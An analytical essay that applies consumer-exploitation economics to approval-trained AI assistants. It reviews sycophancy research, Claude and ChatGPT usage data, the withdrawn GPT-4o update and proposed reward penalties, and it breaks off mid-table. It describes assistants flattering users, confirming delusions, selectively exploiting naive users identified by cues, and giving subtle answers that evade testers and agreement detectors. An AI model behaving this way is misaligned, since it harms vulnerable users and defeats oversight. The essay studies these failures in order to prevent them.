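Occasional users share an assistant with people who use it every day, and economists have long thought that well-informed customers protect everyone else. In *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, Armstrong (2015) examines when informed customers leave the rest better or worse off. These effects are externalities, which are effects that one person's choices have on other people.

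### When informed customers help the others

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply and is worth 100 to every buyer. Informed buyers go to the cheaper shop, while the others walk into one of the two at random. Each shop would like to charge its random visitors 100, but it would also like to undercut its rival and win the informed buyers. In the standard model, which goes back to Hal Varian, the shops keep varying their prices so that neither can predict the other's. Buyers then pay these average prices:

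| Informed share | Informed buyers pay | Uninformed buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 | 81 |
| 50% | 45 | 55 |
| 90% | 9 | 16 |

Uninformed buyers pay less as the informed share grows, even though they have learned nothing. Armstrong calls this a search externality. It disappears if the shops can charge the two groups different prices, for example because informed buyers order through a price comparison website and uninformed buyers walk in. Competition then brings the online price down to zero, and uninformed buyers pay 100 no matter how many buyers are informed.

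In a ripoff externality, by contrast, informed customers pay less because others overpay, as in the cross-subsidy from hidden add-ons, so they lose when others learn. Armstrong points out that this gives informed customers a reason to oppose rules against hidden charges, and that they may be the majority.

Add-ons don't always have this effect. A seller can raise an add-on's price without losing informed customers if they avoid the add-on, but if they need it as much as everyone else does, they will go to another seller. In Armstrong's example of a market where everyone uses the add-on, its price is a third lower when half of the customers are informed than when none are, and it falls to cost when all are. But this again requires sellers to offer everyone the same terms. If sellers can offer two contracts, naive customers pick a bargain with an expensive add-on, informed customers pick a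 fair deal, and neither group affects the other.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, used language models to simulate the sellers and customers of a car rental market with hidden fees. Half of the customers then got an AI assistant that helped them cancel an unwanted add-on. A forecast based on the simulated customers' measured behaviour predicted that customers without an assistant would spend $3.60 more a day, because sellers would raise the basic rate. Over 30 simulated markets, the average increase was $0.40, which could be due to chance. Sellers raised the basic rate, but they also cut the fees for everyone, because they couldn't see who had an assistant. Other versions of the market gave different results depending on how sellers set their fees, and real sellers may behave differently from language models.

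When an assistant gives everyone the same answer, sophisticated users' low ratings protect a naive minority whose share is below ℓ/(g + ℓ), as in the market where everyone uses the add-on. When its answers depend on cues, neither group affects the other, as in the shops with separate prices.

### What testers can find

Most users never test an assistant, but evaluators, journalists and expert users do it for them. A journalist who shows that an assistant praises every business plan helps everyone who would have got the same praise. Testers help less when the assistant treats them differently from ordinary users.

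In the earlier example, 3 percent of sophisticated users showed the cue that triggered an exploitative answer. If ten journalists each have a 3 percent chance of showing it, the chance that none of them does is 74 percent. Longer testing doesn't help if the cue is in what the assistant remembers about each person. Testers can invent naive users and send the same request with and without a suspected cue, but they have to guess which cue to test. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, even a fondness for red could serve as the cue, and standard benchmarks did not detect the targeting.

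Testers may also have to be mistaken about something to notice that a chatbot is too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes two chatbots that helped 24 students fix faulty machine learning programs. One agreed with the students' mistaken ideas, while the other tended to correct them. When a question contained a misconception, an AI judge found the agreeable chatbot more validating 90 percent of the time. On open-ended questions without a misconception, the judge found no clear difference. An expert who asked only well-informed questions might therefore have rated the chatbots as equally good. Yet the students achieved about 49 percent of the possible improvement in their programs with the corrective chatbot and 5 percent with the agreeable one.

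Automatic detectors can check many more conversations than people can. But *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), which tested ways to classify single responses as sycophantic, found that detection worked much worse on AI models missing from the training data. Outside testers face this problem with every new release. A detector that classifies one response at a time also can't show whether a different user would have got a franker answer.

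### Who notices flattery

Each student in *Invisible Saboteurs* used both chatbots without knowing how they differed. Afterwards, seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreement, five noticed some other difference, such as tone, and 12 noticed none. Neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of the subject predicted who noticed. Some students blamed the agreeable chatbot's poor help on their own questions.

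The agreeable chatbot nevertheless harmed frequent users less. It left infrequent users' confidence in correct beliefs about 22 points lower than the corrective chatbot did, on a scale from −100 to 100, but frequent users' only about 4 points lower. This is a rough estimate from a small group, but it fits the earlier hint from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that frequent users learn to discount flattery, even if they can't describe it.

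People who talked about personal conflicts also had trouble recognising flattery. In the written comments Cheng and colleagues examined, 7 percent of participants who had used a flattering AI described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8 percent of those who had used a frank one.

Users may even rate frank assistants lower. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent, and the most agreeable version 9 percent. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and showed no clear preference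 between the ordinary version and the most agreeable one.

Discussions of opinions and emails offer few chances to catch factual errors, so many participants may never have seen the most agreeable version fail. But if most users react to flattery as these participants did, ℓ is close to zero, and flattering everyone raises average approval even if only a very small share of users is naive.

Forum posts show what people do when they notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or asking another company's assistant the same question. Based on a rough count of emotional words, about 9.5 percent of the discussion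 was negative about flattery and 10 percent was positive. People who welcomed it were often dealing with trauma, loneliness or low self-esteem. Some said it had helped them, so they weren't necessarily naive, but those who were naive would have had little reason to complain.

About 8 percent of the discussion concerned instructions that make ChatGPT more critical. These instructions help the people who write them, but those people then stop giving the default answers low ratings. Suppose g is 0.5 and ℓ is 0.1, as before, and half of the sophisticated users have set their assistant to be frank. Flattering everyone else then raises average approval once about 9 percent of users are naive, down from about 17 percent. The threshold falls by the same amount if those sophisticated users switch to a rival instead.

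Knowing about flattery doesn't fully protect a user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence and knows how the chatbot decides what to say. Such a user is less likely than an unsuspecting one to spiral into a false belief, but a sycophantic chatbot can still raise the risk.

### Checking only the surprising answers

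Users can also check an answer against other sources. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a model in which this checking can itself give a company a reason to flatter them. The company earns nothing from agreement, but it wants users to believe that its assistant is as reliable on their topic as on the topics it advertises.

Suppose a user thinks a flat is worth £300,000. The assistant combines this view with its own evidence and arrives at an honest estimate of £320,000. An assistant with better evidence would lean less on the user's view, so its estimates would usually be further from it. A company can therefore make a mediocre assistant look better by having it exaggerate. Suppose the assistant gives its own evidence 30 percent of the weight, while one as reliable as advertised would give it 97 percent. The answer that is best for the company's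 reputation then depends on how often users check:

| Share of answers that users check | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | £336,000 |
| A quarter | £323,800 |
| All | £321,200 |

Checks discourage exaggeration because they reveal how far the answer is from the truth, but they never remove it completely.

Now suppose that users rarely check answers close to what they expected, but check about a quarter of those far from it. A check tends to hurt a mediocre assistant's reputation even when its answer was honest, because its honest answers are usually further from the truth than a better assistant's. The company can avoid checks by moving answers towards what the user expects. In Cheng and Reshidi's example with the same reliabilities, the company does this for about 85 percent of its estimates and exaggerates the rest.

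Users in the model know the company's policy and draw the right conclusions from every answer, so naivety isn't the cause here. Checking mainly the surprising answers can also be sensible, for example when a mistake does more harm if it leads someone to change their plans.

The model predicts that flattery will vary by topic. It disappears where the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised. It also disappears where the assistant knows almost nothing, because the company then exaggerates instead. If the company advertises higher reliability but the assistant knows no more about the topic, flattery eventually spreads to almost every answer for which greater surprise makes users check more. Cheng and Reshidi conclude that removing rewards for agreement wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter, and that if users checked every answer equally often, the company would replace flattery with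 exaggeration.

The company in their model plans its assistant's answers to protect its reputation, and they don't test whether real companies do so. But training on ratings could produce a similar bias without any plan. Suppose users mark a wrong answer down only if they find the mistake, and they check half of the surprising answers but only one in twenty of the expected ones. A mistake that fits the user's view then loses a tenth as much approval as one that contradicts it. Someone who already believes that stopping a medication is safe is unlikely to look up the risk of relapse after a reassuring answer. Even careful users would give few low ratings to reassuring mistakes if they checked answers this way.

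### When naivety costs enough to learn

The models described so far take the share of naive people as given. In Balzer and Young's model, people become sophisticated if they would lose enough by staying naive. Mistakes with payday loans can be large and frequent, and a study Balzer and Young cite found that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future. When mistakes are small, people may not bother to learn. Another study they cite found that subscribers keep paying small charges for services they no longer value.

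Suppose a gym without competitors sells two yearly memberships, each for 100. Going as often as planned is worth 100 to each member and costs the gym 50, but without a commitment, members would never go. Sophisticated members know this and choose the plan that commits them to going, while naive members choose the flexible plan because they expect to go anyway.

The gym can decide how much to encourage members on the flexible plan. If naive members on this plan make three-quarters of their planned visits, they get 75 in value for the 100 they pay. Sophisticated members break even, so naive members are 25 worse off, and this gap is the depth of exploitation. The missed visits also save the gym 12.50 per naive member. The reach of exploitation is the share of people who stay naive.

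People can work out their mistake with some effort, and they do so if the effort required is less than the depth of exploitation. Suppose this effort is spread evenly between 0 and 40 for 80 percent of people, and between 40 and 100 for the rest.

| Depth | Reach | Extra profit per naive member | Extra profit per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5 | 400 |
| 25 | 50% | 12.50 | 625 |
| 50 | 17% | 25 | 417 |
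| 100 | 0% | 50 | 0 |

The gym earns most at a depth of 25. In general, the firm in Balzer and Young's model maximises

reach × (depth − waste)

where waste is the value that nobody gets, such as the missed visits that would have been worth more than they cost. If people couldn't learn, the gym would choose a depth of 100 however many naive members it had. Because they can learn, it holds back, which protects even those who never do.

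#### Why competing firms don't hold back

If several gyms compete, the price of the committing plan falls to its cost of 50, so sophisticated members gain 50. Naive members join the gym with the most attractive offer. Since they never turn up, gyms can offer them unlimited visits for free. They neither pay nor gain anything, so they end up 50 worse off than sophisticated members. A gym that helped them attend would have to charge for the visits, and they would leave for the free offer. Competition therefore raises the depth of exploitation from 25 to 50, and the share of people who stay naive falls from 50 to 17 percent.

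Consumers are still better off overall in this example, because they no longer pay the monopolist's high price. Competition is more likely to leave consumers worse off overall in markets for temptations such as gambling, because the effort of protecting themselves can outweigh what they save. A regulator who saw the share of naive consumers fall might mistake consumers' defense against worse treatment for a sign that competition had educated them.

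#### How help can backfire

Teaching some consumers can lead a monopolist to exploit the rest more deeply. Suppose a course makes learning effortless for the 80 percent who find it easiest. Those who remain naive find learning harder and react less to deeper exploitation, so the gym raises the depth from 25 to 50. The course helps most people, but those who remain naive lose twice as much as before. In one of Balzer and Young's own examples, this effect reduces consumers' total welfare. Education avoids the problem if it gives the most help to the people who find learning hardest.

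Cooling-off periods and late warnings reduce people's reasons to learn for themselves. Suppose a warning has a one in four chance of alerting naive members in time to change plans. The gym can then raise the depth from 25 to 33 without prompting anyone else to work out the mistake in advance. This increase exactly cancels the warning's benefit to consumers. In another of Balzer and Young's examples, strengthening such a policy makes consumers worse off until the chance of rescue exceeds 53 percent.

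Reminders and defaults help some people act as they had planned, which can make naive customers less profitable. The firm then loses less if those customers learn, so it may exploit the remaining ones more. In one example, the depth of exploitation jumps by about 40 percent once such a policy works for 37 percent of consumers.

Armstrong describes a similar problem with price caps. If comparing the two shops' prices costs a buyer 5, about 95 percent of buyers do it, and people spend about 10 on average, including that cost. If a regulator then caps prices at 25, comparing is no longer worth the cost, so nobody does it. Both shops charge 25, and their profits rise fivefold.

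Balzer and Young's results depend on people correctly judging the value of becoming sophisticated before they know what mistake they are making. Balzer and Young argue that people may know they are generally prone to such mistakes, or may learn from experience and advice.

### Whether approval training has a similar restraint

The gym limits how much it harms naive members because it expects to lose them if it harms them more. Training on average approval doesn't account for such losses. A reward model scores an answer by the rating it is likely to get, and the user who stops taking medication presses thumbs up weeks before the relapse. Later changes in the share of naive users don't affect that score. Even a developer without competitors would therefore train its assistant as if that share were fixed.

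Learning could still change later ratings. Suppose that 20 percent of people are naive about a subject when they first use an assistant. Each month, newcomers replace 5 percent of all users, and 15 percent of naive users learn from the results of bad advice. The naive share then settles at about 5 percent, below the earlier threshold of 17 percent, so further training would make the assistant honest with everyone again. But users would then have no bad advice to learn from, and as newcomers arrived, the naive share would climb back towards 20 percent.

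If the assistant has a cue that identifies naive users accurately enough, it can keep exploiting the 5 percent who haven't learned. Learning then reduces the number of users who are exploited, but it creates no training pressure to exploit the remaining ones less severely.

Real users may learn more slowly than in this example, because they often can't tell whether the advice caused a bad outcome. Many serious questions come up only once, so users have no later answer to rate differently. Users who learn may stop using the assistant, which leaves the ratings to those who haven't learned.

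A company's managers can consider long-term effects that its reward model doesn't capture, and they can step in when complaints grow. But users complain only about harm that they notice and trace to the assistant.

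## What the theory predicts for deployed assistants, and what has been observed

Because users complain only about harm they notice, complaints are a poor test of whether deployed assistants exploit naive users. Data on conversations and ratings make a better test. If approval affects these assistants in the way the models suggest, the data should show four patterns:

- Harm occurs in a small share of conversations, because exploitative answers raise average approval only where many users are naive or a cue picks them out.
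- Average ratings hold steady or rise while the harm grows.
- Harmed users approve of the answers that harmed them, unless they see the consequences before they rate.
- Harm is greatest on subjects where users can't easily check an answer.

Most of the published data come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which study their own products.

### Few conversations, but many people

Sharma and colleagues took their 1.5 million conversations from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest for three risks: that the user might come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make decisions and write messages that ought to reflect the user's own values. They call these risks disempowerment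 potential because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

The grades were none, mild, moderate and severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. When people graded a sample of the same conversations, over 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one step of theirs. This standard is loose because it counts mild and moderate as agreeing, so the figures are rough.

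A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The team estimates that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user, given the one-in-300 rate of severe vulnerability.

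The risks also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with about 5 percent of those on health and less than 1 percent of those on software development, the subject of around 40 percent of all conversations. Risk was more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

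This fits the first prediction, but an assistant that agreed with everyone equally would produce much the same pattern, because few people start with a belief that is dangerous to confirm. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often endorsed what the user already thought and rarely invented false information.

OpenAI counts users instead of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of people who show signs of crisis or emotional reliance in a given week. The newsletter Platformer converted the shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time:

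| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly change the figures for such rare events, because even an accurate detector may flag more people who are well than people in crisis. The table counts people who may be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how many of them are naive or how many ChatGPT harmed.

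Suppose 0.15 percent of users were naive and g and ℓ had their earlier values. Exploiting everyone who showed a cue would then raise average approval only if the cue were more than about 133 times as common among naive users as among others. Few phrases are that distinctive, but telling a chatbot that you prefer it to real people may be. OpenAI can detect such statements well enough to count them, and it trains ChatGPT to respond by encouraging contact with other people. Training on approval alone could instead teach a model to respond by deepening the user's attachment.

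### Good ratings for a worse assistant

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is the best-documented case of users approving of a change that made an assistant worse. OpenAI, which withdrew the update, said it had combined a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

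Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The test results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the staff's impressions.

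The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it said the combined changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's assessment, which it called early, doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

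A small change in the weights of the reward signals can make training start to favor flattery. Suppose the main signal lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.03, while flattery raises the predicted chance of a thumbs up by 0.1. If the thumbs signal has 25 percent of the main signal's weight, flattery lowers the total score by 0.005. At 35 percent, flattery raises the score by 0.005, and training starts to make it more common.

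The trial supports the second prediction, since approval held up while behaviour got worse, though approval didn't last long. OpenAI was also watching user feedback during the weekend when it recognised the problem. The model flattered so many people that plenty of them objected, which is how sophisticated users are supposed to protect the rest. If it had flattered only a few vulnerable people, the weekend's feedback might have looked as good as the trial's.

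A trial would have little chance of detecting harm to so few people. Suppose 100,000 users rate one version, another 100,000 rate a second, and 80 percent of each group approve. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, about 70 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania. If all 70 in one group switched from thumbs up to thumbs down, that group's approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.18 points between the groups.

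OpenAI has since reported a test in which users' preferences were similarly uninformative. It gave ChatGPT safety summaries, which help it recognise risks of violence or self-harm that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. Adding them therefore did not lower approval there, but a developer who looked only at those preferences would have no reason to add them and no warning if they stopped working.

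Evidence from Claude covers a longer period. Sharma and colleagues found that risks grew among rated conversations, most sharply around June 2025. People also rated more conversations on risky subjects, but this can't fully explain the growth, because the risks also grew within those subjects. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models probably weren't the only cause.

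These risky conversations received above-average approval across subjects. They also made up a growing share of the total, which would have raised average approval slightly if nothing else had changed. This supports the prediction indirectly, but it doesn't establish that assistants became more harmful while users as a whole grew more satisfied, because the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

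### Before and after regret

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users said they had adopted or acted on a false belief, or they regretted something they had done with Claude's help. Sharma and colleagues found adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of the December conversations and distorted actions, such as sending a message that didn't reflect the user's own values, in 0.018 percent.

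The ratings fit the third prediction. Among rated conversations, those in which users had adopted false beliefs got a thumbs up more often than average. Those with signs of distorted actions or moral judgements, which often included regret, got one far less often.

The team's summaries describe one group of about 50 conversations in which people came to believe in conspiracies, surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings, and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some went on to cancel subscriptions, send confrontational messages or end relationships. In another group of about 50, people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition.

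The contrast comes partly from the method. Thanking Claude for a revelation was one sign of an adopted belief, and regret was one sign of a distorted action, so the method tended to select satisfied people for the first group and dissatisfied people for the second. The result still shows that real users leave approving ratings on conversations that appear to have misled them.

Some of the people who adopted false beliefs had already lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble, yet most of them still believed what Claude had told them. This suggests that the prediction needs a correction, because seeing the consequences lowers approval only if users recognise that the advice caused them.

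In the December data, adopted false beliefs were about 2.7 times as common as distorted actions. Users tend to approve of conversations of the first kind and mark down the second, so if they rated both equally often, more of the harmful conversations they rated would be ones they tend to approve of. But both figures probably miss many cases, and the undercount may be worse for distorted actions, since most people who regret acting on advice won't return to the same conversation to report it.

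### Subjects where users can't check

The fourth prediction explains the gap between software and relationships. A programmer can check an answer by running the code, but someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative has nowhere to look it up. Even among the conversations that risked creating false beliefs, the most common topic was what another person thinks or feels. Claude's second most common fault, after endorsing the user's beliefs, was false precision, such as giving exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly.

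Newer figures from Anthropic are consistent with this. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published by early May 2026, names two subjects as exceptions. It reports sycophantic behaviour in 25 percent of conversations about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, where a user has almost no way of testing a claim about their spiritual calling.

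In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company flatters users to avoid checks, and exaggerates where no one can check. Spiritual claims are hard to check, so if Claude is most sycophantic about spirituality, users' liking for agreement seems to explain the flattery there better than a wish to avoid checks.

However, neither set of figures isolates the effect of users being able to check the answer. Sharma and colleagues designed their scales to detect threats to people's beliefs and values, and such threats seldom come up when someone asks for help fixing a program. People who discuss relationships are also more likely to be in distress, and they may push harder for agreement. A fairer test would compare questions that differ only in how easily the user could verify the answer, such as what a lease permits and what a landlord secretly intends.

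### What a standard preference model selected

If users approve of harmful conversations, the models that score answers during training may have learned to favor them too. Sharma and colleagues tested this and found little sign of it. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a harmful answer, such as a dubious claim to confirm or a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers from a smaller model instructed to give them.

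Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 prompts. A preference model of the same size, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best answer from smaller and larger samples of these. As the samples grew, the share of chosen answers that disempowered the user barely changed. The team also selected answers with two artificial scorers, one that always avoided disempowering answers when it could and one that always chose them. The preference model's results fell between those of the two scorers and didn't lean strongly towards either.

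This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which users like harmful answers, reward models learn to score them highly, and training makes them more common. Developers can evidently build a preference model without the tendency seen in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

But a neutral preference model doesn't counteract another signal that favours harmful answers, such as a heavily weighted prediction of thumbs up. The overall result may also hide opposite tendencies on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models. If a preference model rewarded flattery on some of the 360 prompts and punished it on others, the average could be neutral while training taught an assistant to distinguish between them.

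Choosing among 32 answers also tests only what the assistant already does fairly often. An answer it gives once in 1,000 tries would appear in only about 3 percent of such batches, but repeated rounds of training can make it more common. The prompts were artificial, so they can't show how the preference model scores real naive users' conversations.

### Whether any deployed assistant has learned to target

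No public evidence shows that a deployed assistant has learned from ratings to exploit naive users selectively. Researchers would need to show that an assistant answers the same request differently when the user shows signs of being naive, that the different answer wins approval but leaves the user worse off, and that training on approval caused the difference. Williams and colleagues showed all of this in simulated therapy conversations, but studies of commercial assistants have established only parts of it.

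The largest part of the evidence concerns how assistants respond to cues about the user. They agree more with people who seem unwilling to hear disagreement, and also when they have a profile of the user. But this could come from learning to imitate human conversation, from instructions to personalise, or from annotators' preferences.

Sharma and colleagues used data from real users, but the data can't show whether an assistant targets vulnerable users or is equally sycophantic to everyone. Suppose an assistant agrees with three in ten mistaken beliefs, whoever holds them. A user who misremembers the year a film came out loses nothing, while one who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may lose a friend or a home. The harm would fall on few people, who would be more vulnerable than average and often approve of the responses, even though the assistant treated everyone alike. Vulnerable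 users also ask about different things, so the higher risk in their conversations doesn't show that Claude would have been more honest with other users who asked the same things.

The GPT-4o update looks more like uniform sycophancy than targeting of particular users. OpenAI described a general change in the model's personality, which it recognised within days. It said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, which is how one might expect targeting to begin. But it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly, and it didn't suggest that the model had singled out people who would reward flattery.

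The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since outside tests such as Conlon and Schwardmann's could easily have missed targeting. Developers are in a much better position to look, because they have the ratings and can send matched prompts to versions of a model from before and after training on them. If a cue that the user is naive changed the model's responses little before training and a lot afterwards, that would be strong evidence of learned targeting.

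Until then, uniform sycophancy is the simpler explanation of the public record. It can produce all four patterns on its own, so finding them supports the view that approval is a poor measure of welfare, but not the more specific claim that assistants have learned which users to exploit.

### What developers state they train for

OpenAI now comes close to explicitly rejecting training for approval in its published aims. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, posted on 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

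*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants GPT to consider how users would respond if they had relevant information or more time to think. For example, GPT can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it should leave the decision to the user instead of acting on its own prediction of what they would eventually choose.

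This passage directly addresses the problem of naive users. If a user asked about stopping medication, a model that followed the passage would explain the risk of relapse and then respect the user's choice.

The new Spec also explains how GPT should use memories and past conversations to infer what people want. Those memories and conversations can contain the same cues that make targeting possible. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI lets users ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it.

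That rule protects users who don't ask for one-sided encouragement. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a naive user can still request such encouragement. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them poor guides to hard cases such as this one.

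A developer's stated aims also have limited effect unless it tests for them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the company had no sycophancy test that could delay a release. It promised to add one, and to block future releases over behavioural problems even if user trials went well. In October 2025, it also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

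OpenAI's own figures suggest that measuring a problem helps reduce it. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65 percent in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80 percent in conversations involving emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on hard cases found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers, a smaller improvement. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even expert judgment is an uncertain standard for training.

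Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that other developers have published documents of this kind. Microsoft released one in September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue more, while OpenAI's Spec relies more on principles and rules. These documents are statements of intent rather than legal duties, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

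Some developers now generate training examples from such documents, so the stated aims directly influence the model. But Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in this stage of training. An assistant can therefore learn both from examples written to discourage flattery and from people who reward it, and the published documents don't show which has more influence when the two conflict.

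## Changing the objective, the information or the rules

When training examples discourage flattery but ratings reward it, a developer can change the reward so that it no longer favors flattery. In the earlier model, an exploitative answer raises average approval when n × g is greater than (1 − n) × ℓ. The developer can lower g, penalize the exploitative answer, or weaken the cue that separates naive users from everyone else.

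### A penalty on agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They make it just large enough that training doesn't raise the rate of such agreement above the starting model's. They prove that, of all the ways to meet this condition, theirs moves the assistant least from where ordinary training would have taken it. The penalty is

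(1/β) × ln(average e^(β × reward) of agreeing answers / average e^(β × reward) of correcting answers)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If encouragement always earns 0.5 more than honesty from naive users, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels g exactly. At β = 10, the assistant then encourages 1 percent of these users to stop their medication, the same share as before training. Without the penalty, it would encourage 60 percent of them to stop.

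When answers vary in quality, the penalty has to grow with optimization pressure. In the earlier example, most encouraging answers were clumsy, but one in ten was subtle and scored higher than honest answers. Encouraging answers score lower than honest ones on average, so a developer who compared averages would add no penalty. The formula also gives a penalty of zero at β = 5, but 0.08 at β = 10 and 0.18 at β = 20. The penalty controls only how often the assistant encourages people. At β = 20, encouragement stays at 1 percent of replies, but nearly all of it becomes the subtle kind, which started at only 0.1 percent of replies.

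Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs, set so that agreement doesn't rise on average. Agreement can still rise for a minority under this condition. Suppose that 2 percent of users are naive, the reward model can tell who they are, and β is 10. Training makes the assistant encourage sophisticated users less often, so it can encourage naive users more often without raising the average. A penalty of about 0.075 keeps the overall rate at 1 percent, yet the assistant still encourages 41 percent of naive users. To protect them, the developer would have to apply the condition to them separately or raise everyone's penalty to 0.5.

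The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, training a small classifier, or reading the signal from the assistant's internal activity. On ordinary conversations, a language model can judge agreement about as well as people can. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, four research assistants rated flattery and agreement in 160 conversations from the experiment. Their ratings correlated with a language model's at least as closely as with one another's.

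Training is a harder test for the detector because it favours the answers the detector misses. If the detector misses one encouraging answer in ten, and the penalty cancels the advantage of the rest, the assistant encourages about 14 percent of naive users at β = 10. The detector misses about 94 percent of those answers. Shapira and colleagues expect such errors because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief by omission. The booking assistant that began talking users out of their trips got past a judge in a similar way.

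Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and found less sycophancy when they picked the best of several answers. The main drawback of a penalty is its effect on users who are right. If the detector mistakes a true belief for a false one, the assistant gets a higher reward for contradicting it.

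### Protecting the group with the lowest score

Other researchers want to replace the average because it can neglect minorities. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. They form the groups by alternately assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. At each step of training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the assistant to raise that reward.

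The worst-group method works well when groups differ in taste. In one experiment, 80 percent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. When the majority was ten times as large as the minority, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

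A worst-group objective would help the students who need to hear about Pell Grants. But each group's score comes from its own preferences, and naive users prefer the answers that harm them. The next table uses the approval rates from the earlier example, with 2 percent of users naive.

| Policy | Naive approval | Sophisticated approval | Lowest group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
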